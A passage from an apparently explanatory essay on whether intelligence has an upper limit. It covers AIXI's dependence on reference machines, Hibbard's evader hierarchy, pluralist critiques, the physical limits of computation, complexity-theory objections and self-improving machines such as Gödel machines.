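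This AIXI is the most intelligent agent on the measure that uses its own machine, but an AIXI of this kind can score as close to the minimum as one likes on the measure that uses an ordinary machine. The ordinary AIXI can also score badly if the measure changes. Suppose 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's usual first action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the top as one likes if the measure uses the right machine.

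No agent is more intelligent than another if we avoid weights by requiring the more intelligent agent to do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another that does the reverse. So the order of the agents depends on the choice of weights, although a change of scale preserves it.

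Each reference machine still has a maximum, so this result doesn't refute the claim that a mathematical ceiling exists. But it means that AIXI is a family of agents, one for each machine, and that each is the best only by its own machine's standard. In 2012 Hutter called the measure "unbiased" and "objective". Three years later, he and Leike concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory", though they thought it might still serve as a gold standard for AI.

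The obvious remedy is to find a natural reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they simulate each other, but found that no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine. This doesn't settle which machine should be the standard, and it may not exclude the bad ones. With the numbers above, a seven-bit translator is enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the bad one, and if the routine is simple, the translator in the other direction can be fairly short too.

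Making AIXI explore more helps it overcome a bad start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if it were true. This improves long-run behaviour, but the score still depends on the choice of weights. Leike and Hutter warn that thorough exploration can also be very harmful, because the agent has to try actions it expects to be disastrous.

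These reference machines are contrived, and nobody would use one to compare a physicist with a program that does nothing. The result shows only that mathematics doesn't rule them out, so people have to decide which environments count. Once they choose a broad range of tasks that matter to them, a machine that does better than humans at nearly all of those tasks will rank above humans under most reasonable weightings of the tasks.

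In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) thinks it is a mistake to call software intelligent by itself, because what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it. Bennett therefore describes the agent as part of its environment. In this theory, the most intelligent learner picks the rule that fits its examples while restricting everything else as little as possible. This gives an upper bound that Bennett calls objective, but it assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett justifies this assumption on the grounds that the environment does not favor any goal. Someone who rejects the assumption will also reject the bound. No real system could reach the bound, because that would require an unlimited vocabulary for describing the world.

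### A measure with no top

Hibbard had two other complaints about Legg and Hutter's measure. It gives less credit for environments with longer programs, although these are usually harder. All the environments above some level of complexity together count for less than a single simple one. When we judge people, though, we are more impressed by someone who solves a problem nobody else can. The measure also counts rewards from the first step, while we usually give people time to learn before we test them.

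In 2011 he proposed an alternative in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*. It uses the game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The agent being tested plays the *predictor*, which wins if the choices match. Its opponent, the *evader*, wins if they differ. The agent passes against an evader if it wins every round from some point on.

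Hibbard arranges the evaders in levels. In one version, level *m* contains every evader with at most *m* internal states, which are its only memory of earlier rounds. An evader with one state can respond only to the predictor's last move, so there are four of them: always play 0, always play 1, copy the last move, or play its opposite. A predictor that simulates all four and follows the first one that has not yet been wrong will make at most three mistakes. An agent's score is the highest level at which it passes against every evader. If two agents reach the same level, the one that needs fewer rounds is more intelligent.

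This method works at every level, but the number of evaders grows very quickly, from 512 with two states to about 10²⁷ with ten, though many of them behave identically. However large a predictor is, a larger evader can simulate it and play the opposite of its next guess. So every predictor has a finite score, and another can always score higher.

This measure has no mathematical ceiling, but there could still be a physical one. Hibbard preferred the version with finite machines because, according to current physics, the universe contains only a finite amount of information, which limits how large a predictor can be. A measure without a top also doesn't guarantee an explosion. If each level takes vastly more computing than the last, machines could keep improving forever but very slowly.

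The numbers on the levels are also somewhat arbitrary. Hibbard's other version ranks evaders by how many computing steps they may use. He suggested that this limit stay the same every round in each of the first 100 levels and rise in proportion to the round number in the next 100. An agent that can beat evaders allowed 50 steps in round 1, 100 in round 2 and so on would be at level 150. If he had used 1,000 fixed-limit levels instead of 100, the same agent would be at level 1,050. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) keeps his basic idea that defeating opponents whose computing time grows faster takes more intelligence, and surveys other ways to measure this growth.

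A bigger weakness is that the test consists of one game. Hibbard chose matching pennies because he considered prediction fundamental to intelligence, but an agent could excel at that game and be unable to do much else.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) measures intelligence with ordinals, numbers that extend counting past infinity, and uses them to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion. It proves that an agent is more intelligent than any agent it totally endorses. Roughly, totally endorsing another agent means knowing how it works and knowing that everything it knows is true. If each machine in a series totally endorsed its successor, each would be less intelligent than the one before, and the series would have to end because ordinals can't decrease forever. But designers don't need this much certainty, since developers today build better models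 without fully understanding how their existing ones work.

### Many abilities

Two essays published in 2017 disputed the idea that intelligence has a single scale. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to call a machine "smarter than humans". A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" that intelligence depends on the body and environment it developed for. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. If he is right, improving a brain without changing its surroundings would soon stop helping.

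Chollet later proposed a measure that, as Ord explains it, defines intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. It is capability per unit of input, where the input includes training data, computing and built-in knowledge. By this measure, someone who reaches a given level at chess after 100 games is more intelligent than someone who needs 10,000. The measure may have its own top, because according to Genewein and colleagues, the theory of AIXI sets a limit on how efficiently any system can learn from data. But _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025) calls Chollet's measure "highly subjective", like Legg and Hutter's, because both treat intelligence as a property of software.

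The disagreement is much older than AI. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) traces it to the psychologists Charles Spearman and Godfrey Thomson. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Spearman attributed this to a single general ability. Thomson showed that many small abilities could produce the same pattern if each test drew on a lot of them. Even if Spearman was right about people, the pattern may not hold for machines, as Chalmers himself points out. For example, a chess program can play chess well and do nothing else.

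*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) uses the term *commensurability* for the assumption that Kelly rejects, that all forms of intelligence can be compared on one dimension or a few. Legg and Hutter build this assumption into their formula by adding up an agent's results from different environments.

Without this assumption, there may be no such thing as the most intelligent possible agent. For example, one machine might be the best possible mathematician and another the best possible negotiator, while no machine can be both because each skill needs all the available memory. Intelligence as a whole would then have no ceiling, even though each skill would. Both machines could still be better than any human at both skills, and everyone could agree on this without deciding how much each skill matters. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent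 machine requires only this kind of superiority, across all intellectual activities.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes an argument that the debate over whether machines may surpass us in general intelligence is "ill-framed and therefore sterile" because we can't compute an upper bound on machine intelligence. But we can compare two agents without an upper bound, just as we can tell which of two people is taller without knowing how tall a person can be.

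Chalmers answers pluralists with a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence and requires an explosion in only one ability we care about. This is a good answer to someone who denies that machines could far surpass us because intelligence is not one thing. But it doesn't support the idea of a single ceiling, since programming ability might stop improving at one level and scientific ability at another. Ord adds that a narrow measure can go to infinity while a broader one stays finite, so an explosion in programming ability might leave some other abilities below the human level.

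The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different objection, that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it tries to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion by that measure would still be enormously important. He added that the argument for an explosion might also work with a less anthropocentric measure, and that Dennett had given no reason to reject any of its premises. Chalmers seems right about the explosion, but a human-centred measure is a poorer guide to the ceiling. If it includes only tasks that people already understand well enough to mark, a machine could get full marks and still be far below the best possible intelligence.

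Some recent work tries to remove the human standpoint. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) agrees with Dennett that our understanding of intelligence is highly anthropocentric, but concludes that we urgently need a universal definition to compare humans with AI. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes one that credits a system for independent correct outputs and divides that credit by the system's capacity. A short program that multiplies would score higher than a table of a million multiplications that gives the same answers, because the program needs far less capacity. The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity to decide whether outputs are independent, which is meant to make the result depend on the outputs and not on the observer. But Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of reference machine. That choice should matter little for long outputs,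 though it could decide whether two short answers count as independent.

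## The physical limits of computation

People disagree about how to measure intelligence, and by some measures it has no maximum. But the laws of physics limit how fast a piece of matter can compute, how much information it can hold and how quickly its parts can communicate, whatever program it runs. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, calls the existence of such limits indisputable but does not discuss their values. The values matter because a limit just above the brain's capacity would have very different consequences from one that is 10³⁰ times higher.

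### Energy and speed

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no computer or living system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass, including its power supply. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit*, the figure comes from E = mc², which gives the energy in a gram of matter, and from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how accurately anyone can measure energy. Critics later objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle.

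Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, put the idea on a firmer footing. They count an operation as a change from one quantum state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. They proved that such a change takes at least

t = h/4E,

where *h* is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. A system that only flips back and forth can therefore make up to 4E/h changes a second. One that runs through a long series of different states can make 2E/h, or half as many, so an extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second.

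A similar, older formula used the *spread* of a system's energy instead of the average. The spread can be arbitrarily large even when the average is small, so the older formula didn't limit what a computer could do with a given supply of energy. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) combined the two formulas and proved that the result is tight, meaning no stricter bound of this kind is possible.

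Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applied the limit to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², so the limit of 4E/h is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Bremermann's conjecture gives a surprisingly close figure of 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the same mass, although his argument contains a mistake. Dividing the laptop into many parallel processors would not raise the total, because each processor would have less energy and run more slowly.

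### The cost of erasing a bit

Another limit concerns heat. In the 1950s, von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must give off some minimum amount of heat. Rolf Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so one can always work out the input from the output. AND gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and one can't tell which from the output alone. The lost information can't physically vanish. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

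Each lost bit costs at least k·T·ln 2 joules, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A device that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, could therefore erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

A computer could do more with each joule by running at a lower temperature or by not erasing information. In deep space, at about 3 kelvin, it could erase about a hundred times as many bits per joule as at room temperature. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can perform any computation using only steps that lose no information. Such a computer would draw energy from a battery for each step and return it afterwards. But real computers make errors, and correcting them requires erasing the incorrect bits, so Lloyd expects any actual computer to give off some heat.

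### Memory and distance

Jacob Bekenstein's limit applies to memory. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is *h* divided by 2π and *c* is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's own estimate for the laptop is much lower, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because matter comes close to Bekenstein's limit only when it collapses into a black hole. The limit also falls as the sphere shrinks. A kilogram compressed into a black hole could hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five million gigabytes, although it could still perform as many operations a second as before.

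The speed of light limits how large a mind can be if its parts have to work closely together. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer could be that wide and have no longer delays between its parts than a brain has. But if the computer also thinks a million times as fast as a brain, a delay of 1.5 milliseconds will seem like 25 minutes. To be as closely connected as a brain at that speed, it would have to be no more than 45 centimetres wide. A larger mind could still think that fast, but its parts would have to work more independently, like people who write to each other.

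Communication has already reached this limit. A commenter on *two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that messages have travelled around the Earth at the speed of light for many decades. The increase in speed was very large, and nobody can repeat it.

### Why the ultimate laptop is not a target

Hutter cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second for the human brain. One way to get such a figure, described in *Brain limits*, is to multiply roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, by ten impulses a second. Here is how a brain at the top of this range compares with what physics allows:

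| Machine | Operations a second | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 20 watts at room temperature, erasing ten bits per calculation | 7 × 10²⁰ | 70,000 times |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ times |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10³⁴ times |

The figure of ten bits per calculation comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note by a research organisation. The last two rows somewhat exaggerate the gaps, because Lloyd counts single bit flips and one multiplication takes many. Even if each multiplication took ten thousand, the gaps would still be enormous.

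The figure in the last row is a bound that nobody should expect to come close to. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is locked up in the mass of its particles, whereas the ultimate laptop would have to convert its entire mass into energy and use all of it for computing. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". It would also have to get rid of its errors, which would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong. That is slightly more power than the Sun gives off, and all of it would have to pass through the laptop's surface.

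Lloyd's figure of 10⁴⁰ for ordinary matter assumes that each atomic nucleus stores one bit and that each bit can flip 10¹⁵ times a second. Such a computer doesn't require an explosion, but heat is still a problem. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So nearly all of its operations would have to be reversible. Getting information in and out would also be hard. At a trillion bits a second, reading 10²³ bits of memory once would take thousands of years.

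The second row is therefore the most useful comparison for the kind of machine people know how to build. It still leaves a lot of room above the brain, but 70,000 is far smaller than 5 × 10³⁴.

### Inward and outward explosions

A civilisation of machines could get more computing power by making better computers or by making more of them. Hutter calls the first an *inward* explosion and the second an *outward* explosion. In an inward explosion, the machines turn a fixed amount of matter into increasingly efficient computers. This stops when the matter has become *computronium*, the best computer that physics allows per unit of matter. In an outward explosion, the computers stay equally efficient but take up more and more matter, until they have used all they can reach and convert, whether on the Earth, in the galaxy or in the universe.

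Hutter notes that today's growth is both inward, because companies make computers faster, and outward, because they make more of them. The difference matters to people outside the explosion. If it were inward, they would soon be unable to follow what was happening, but the machines wouldn't need anything more from them. In an outward explosion, they would have to compete with the machines for matter, and Hutter expects that they could only flee for a short time.

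An intelligence explosion that spreads through space has to slow down long before it runs out of matter. Machines that spread in all directions at the speed of light reach a volume that grows with the cube of the time, so they have to travel about 26% farther to double it. After ten years the next doubling takes at least 2.6 years, and after a thousand years it takes at least 260. Matter is also spread very unevenly on these scales, with mostly empty space between the stars. Growth therefore can't keep doubling at regular intervals, let alone at shorter and shorter ones. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates an upper bound on the computing that all the matter in the universe can have done since the beginning.

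### How much room is left

A note from Forethought tries to estimate how far AI could progress before it reaches limits like these. The note leaves aside laws, costs and other human constraints, and measures progress in *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new method needs only a tenth of the computing to train an equally good model, effective compute rises tenfold. The note looks for the limit in three areas.

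The limit on chip technology is the simplest to estimate. At room temperature, a joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits, which allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations at ten bits each. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³ calculations per joule, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million, which Forethought rounds down to a million. Present kinds of chip could improve only by a factor of about 200, and going further would require new technology. Reversible computing might exceed the three-million limit.

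The estimate for chip production is based on energy. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as much computing. Capturing all the Sun's light would multiply that by roughly another billion.

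For software, the note compares AI with people. A brain that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years, so Forethought uses that figure for the computation in a human education. It assumed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ calculations to train. If each of these is as useful as one of the brain's, learning as efficiently as a human would be a 100,000-fold improvement. The note then multiplies this by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because human learning is far from ideal. People spend little of their lives in focused study, they have to coordinate through language, and their brains evolved through blind search. The result is a total improvement of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 10¹².

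The factors multiply:

| What improves | Growth in effective compute | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 10¹² | 40 |
| Software and chip technology | 10¹⁸ | 60 |
| Both, and chip production using sunlight on the Earth | 10²³ | 76 |
| Both, and chip production using all the Sun's light | 10³² | 106 |

Hutter calls an explosion driven by better chips "inward" and one driven by more chips "outward". Better software fits neither term because the hardware stays the same.

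The number for software is the largest in the first three rows and the least certain. It depends on a guess about a future model and a judgement about how wasteful human learning is, not on any law of physics, and its range covers a factor of a million. The numbers for chips and sunlight have a better basis, though they describe what is possible, not what anyone will build. Forethought calls the note rough and adds that progress could slow down long before it approaches these limits.

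### Why a limit on computing is not a limit on intelligence

The intelligence of a finite computer has a physical ceiling. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible starting states. Any finite list of scores has a highest one, so on any fixed measure of intelligence, at least one starting state is unsurpassed. This is true even of Hibbard's measure, which has no mathematical maximum. Yampolskiy similarly concludes from the amount of matter in the universe that there is "a definite theoretical upper limit on achievable intelligence".

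The physical limits of computation are good evidence that intelligence has a ceiling, but we learn almost nothing from them about how high it is. The number of possible programs for a computer with 10³¹ bits of memory has about 3 × 10³⁰ digits, so nobody can try them all to find the best. The best might be only slightly better than existing programs, or it might be better in ways we can't imagine, and we can't determine which from the number of operations the computer performs per second.

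More computing may also bring no improvement. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly cannot get better at it, and researchers have solved checkers too. Yampolskiy thinks such limits, which come from the problems rather than the hardware, may be the bigger obstacle to self-improvement. Hutter notes that on realistic learning problems, many algorithms improve with extra computing at first but eventually level off below the optimum.

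A lack of new information may also limit a machine's intelligence. Hutter considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It has more time to reflect on each observation, so its decisions should improve. But it gets fewer observations per hour of its own thinking, and he suspects that any agent can do only so much with limited information.

### Hawkins's objection

*IEEE Spectrum* interviewed scientists and business people for "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity", an article in its June 2008 special report on the singularity. Only three of them expected a singularity within 70 years. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing and of the brain-research company Numenta, was among the sceptics. He argued that there are limits to how big and fast computers can be, even if they design themselves, and that self-improvement would only get us to the same limits "a bit faster".

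This is a good argument against a singularity in the strict sense, but many supporters had already given up that idea. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known of them, wrote in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* that the singularity would not bring infinite computing or infinite intelligence, only vast amounts of both. Hawkins's argument doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, which needs only a high limit and a rapid rise towards it.

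Whether self-improvement would reach the limit only "a bit faster" depends on how high the limit is. Suppose computing power doubles every two years and the limit is 10¹⁸ times today's level, as in Forethought's second row. Reaching it takes sixty doublings, or 120 years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series, the same sixty doublings take less than four years. People would have several generations to adapt on the first path but only a few years on the second. If the limit were only ten times today's level, the steady path would take less than seven years, and Hawkins would be right that self-improvement makes little difference.

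Hawkins could reply, as Hanson did to Yudkowsky, that progress may get harder as intelligence increases, but that objection doesn't depend on physical limits. Hutter accepts those limits, but thinks that turning the whole planet into computronium would change the world enough to reasonably approximate a true singularity.

### The Manhattan Project in one second

Chalmers uses a thought experiment to answer someone who accepts that computers can become far faster but doubts that they can become far more intelligent, perhaps because human ways of thinking are already close to the best possible. He imagines a being, made up of human geniuses, that does five years of the Manhattan Project's work in one second through speed and numbers alone. If its members were AI+ systems instead, he adds, the being would surpass us by even more.

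Physics seems to allow this. If 300 geniuses each have a brain that does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, together they do about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations in five years. A machine at Landauer's limit that erased ten bits per calculation would need about 14 million joules, or four kilowatt-hours, to do the same number, which is enough to run an electric oven for two hours. To finish in one second, it would need about 14 megawatts. A machine built with the chips of 2025 would need about 47 terawatts, more than twice the power that humanity uses.

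The speed of light would limit how quickly the team could communicate. In a machine ten metres across, a message from one end to the other would take about five seconds of the team's own time, a minor delay. If the machine were spread around the world, a message to the far side would take about four months, longer than a letter by ship in the 1940s.

Whether so much speed counts as intelligence is partly a matter of definition, and the answer would make little difference to someone who had to compete with a being that fast. Chalmers suggests in his reply to Hutter that we can usually tell faster hardware from better algorithms, and can then decide which of them to call a gain in intelligence.

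A more serious doubt is whether thinking was what took the time. The Manhattan Project also had to run experiments and build enormous factories, and a faster mind can't speed these up a hundred million times. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* accepts as plausible that AIs could improve very quickly once they do all of AI research, but questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is what holds back most other technology. Such a shortage was only part of what held back the bomb. However brilliant or fast a physicist is, uranium has to stay in a reactor for weeks or months before it contains enough plutonium to be worth extracting.

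## Limits on what a machine can design

Physics allows for machines far more powerful than a brain, but somebody has to design them. A better design can exist, and even be known to exist, without anyone being able to find it. Machines that could not find better designs would stop improving, no matter how far they were below the physical limit.

### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

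Drew McDermott, who also objected that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit, tried to refute Chalmers's argument with a theorem. The argument relied on an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve. McDermott (2012) concluded in *Theorem (informal statement)* that no such methods exist unless P = NP.

*P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2016) explains P and NP, two classes of yes-or-no problems, for non-specialists. A problem is in P if a computer can always solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, anybody can see whether a finished jigsaw puzzle fits together, even if finding the right arrangement takes an enormous number of tries. Most computer scientists believe,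 though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick general method for finding them.

Suppose a puzzle consists of *n* yes-or-no choices, and a computer checks a billion combinations a second. With 50 choices, it needs about 13 days to try them all. With 100 choices, it needs 40 trillion years, while a method that took n³ steps would finish in a thousandth of a second. A computer a thousand times as fast could try every combination for only ten more choices in the same time. Complexity therefore looks like an obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because a much better machine might solve only slightly larger problems.

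Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon pointed out that McDermott required a lot of an extendible method, in a reply Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong in *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers*. Each improvement has to produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every problem up to a certain size in an *NP-complete* class, and this size has to grow with each improvement. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for all the others.

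Such a method would imply that P = NP, at least if the improvements are quick. To solve a large puzzle, one could run the improvements until the program could handle puzzles of that size, and then give it the puzzle. This procedure would quickly solve any puzzle in the class.

Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true, but argued that an intelligence explosion only needs a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Such a program wouldn't have to solve every large puzzle quickly, since humans can't do that either. Muehlhauser sent this reply to McDermott, who said he agreed with it.

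McDermott had also argued, in his *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs an extendible method only for the small step from AI to AI+. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. His reply answers the objection to the first step, but the later steps still depend on the proportionality thesis.

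Aaronson makes a similar point to Muehlhauser and Salamon's. If P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to brains as much as to computers, and machines would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat us. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways in which people already get around hard problems, such as accepting a nearly optimal answer. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, researchers have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

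These successes don't show that every hard problem has a good shortcut. Aaronson notes that cryptography depends on problems that have none, and that our experience is biased because nobody tries searches that seem hopeless, such as looking for a ten-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia. Finding the best possible design for a mind may be a search of this kind. If so, machines might never find that design, but they could still find many that are better than a brain.

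The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. If a team at level 1 can build a machine at level 2, that machine can build one at about 2.83, because twice the ability lets it do twice the work. The next two machines reach about 3.36 and 3.67, and later machines approach level 4 but never exceed it. Naam thought the first machine could build a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, but that figure assumes that a team at level 1 can build only a machine at level 1.

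This result depends on giving every generation the same time and hardware. To keep doubling, the machines at levels 2, 4 and 8 would need two, four and eight times as much computing as Naam's calculation assumes. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that a powerful machine could get more computing, as people have done. The doublings would then continue until the machines ran out of hardware or time.

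### Machines of a higher class

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that the obstacle is the kind of machine rather than time. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord put ordinary computers in a class called M2, whose members can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do. Machines in a higher class, M3, could also solve problems that no ordinary program can, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Since a machine in M2 can't create one in M3, Bringsjord concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++.

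The argument fails at its further premise, that AI++ has to be in M3. Chalmers points out that if humans are in M2, the class already contains mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of M2. AIXI is outside M2 because no computer can run it exactly, but there may be an enormous range of intelligence between humans and AIXI.

Chalmers also doubts the claim that machines in M2 can never create one in M3. The theorem covers only creation by computing, from the machine's own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, an ordinary AI with a laboratory might learn to build something that uses them, just as a person can build a nuclear reactor without uranium in the brain.

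Bringsjord also argued that humans are in M3 while AI is restricted to M2, so AI could never reach even our level. Chalmers sees little reason to think that humans are in M3. If we are, our brains presumably rely on some natural process that ordinary computers lack, and engineers might be able to use it too.

Yampolskiy, who lists many possible limits on self-improving software, reports a related view from the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann. Wiedermann places minds in an infinite hierarchy of computing power and thinks machines are unlikely to exceed the human level. But he accepts that they will be much faster and more reliable than humans at solving the problems humans can solve. That would be enough for a speed explosion, and possibly for much of what people mean by an intelligence explosion.

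Yampolskiy also tries to prove that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption.

The contradiction comes from using "can solve" both for what a program can solve now and for what it can solve after redesigning itself. A student who can't read Japanese today may be able to read it after three years of study. Those years make a difference even if, in the second sense, the student "could" read Japanese all along. Likewise, a program that needs a year to redesign itself and then solves each problem in a second has improved a great deal, even if a patient observer could have predicted every step.

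### How much a program can add to itself

A program's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Yampolskiy cites an argument that a program can't output another program of greater complexity. He also reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that over *n* rounds of self-improvement, a program's complexity can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of *n*.

"Take the first program and let it improve itself *n* times" fully describes the *n*th version, and the only new information in that description is the number *n*. Writing down a million takes about 20 bits, so a million rounds add roughly 20 bits of information to the original program.

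Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. But a program can gain a lot of skill without gaining complexity. A short program that contains the rules of noughts and crosses can work out the best move in every position and save them in a table. The table is barely more complex than the program, because the program is enough to produce it, yet a player who uses the table never loses. The limit doesn't apply to a machine that uses sensors or reads books, because such a machine takes in new information from outside.

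Shane Legg proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a program able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of about *n* bits or more. The programs he considered predict the next bit of a sequence, and a program has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. No such program can learn the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the program predicts. Hibbard's evaders work the same way. Producing this sequence takes only the predictor and a short extra instruction, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity well below *n* bits therefore fails on at least one sequence within the *n*-bit limit.

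Together with Mahoney's result, Legg's theorem implies that a closed program can never greatly increase the complexity of the sequences it is guaranteed to learn by rewriting itself. But the theorem applies only to a program that has to learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, including those constructed to defeat it. A machine could surpass us at physics or engineering without being able to do this. The limit is also very loose, because a one-gigabyte program can have a complexity of up to eight billion bits, far more than it takes to write down any known law of physics.

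The mathematician Samuel Alexander reached a seemingly stronger result in *AGI and the Knight–Darwin Law* (2020). The biologists Thomas Knight and Charles Darwin thought that no species could fertilize itself forever without an occasional cross between two parents. Alexander proves something similar for idealized machines. His paper uses ordinals to measure intelligence, as *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* does. If each machine creates the next one alone, intelligence falls with every generation until the line ends, and only a machine with more than one parent can avoid this decline.

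The measure scores a machine by how large an ordinal it can describe. In Alexander's argument, a parent knows its child's entire program and knows that everything the child believes is true. It therefore knows that everything the child will ever name as an ordinal really is one. The parent scores higher because it can describe the first ordinal larger than all of those, which the child can't.

Real designers are seldom this certain, and without that certainty the child may well score higher than the parent. The measure is also far from what people usually mean by intelligence, since few practical tasks require naming very large ordinals.

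### Waiting for a proof

A machine could also get stuck because its design requires certainty before any change. In *Gödel Machines*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) describes his design for such a machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, he presents the idea as a formal version of Good's remarks on an intelligence explosion.

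A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what is known about the environment and how much reward each outcome brings. While the first program works, the second searches for a proof that switching to some new code now would bring more expected reward than keeping the current code. As soon as it finds one, the machine switches to the new code, which can replace even the proof searcher.

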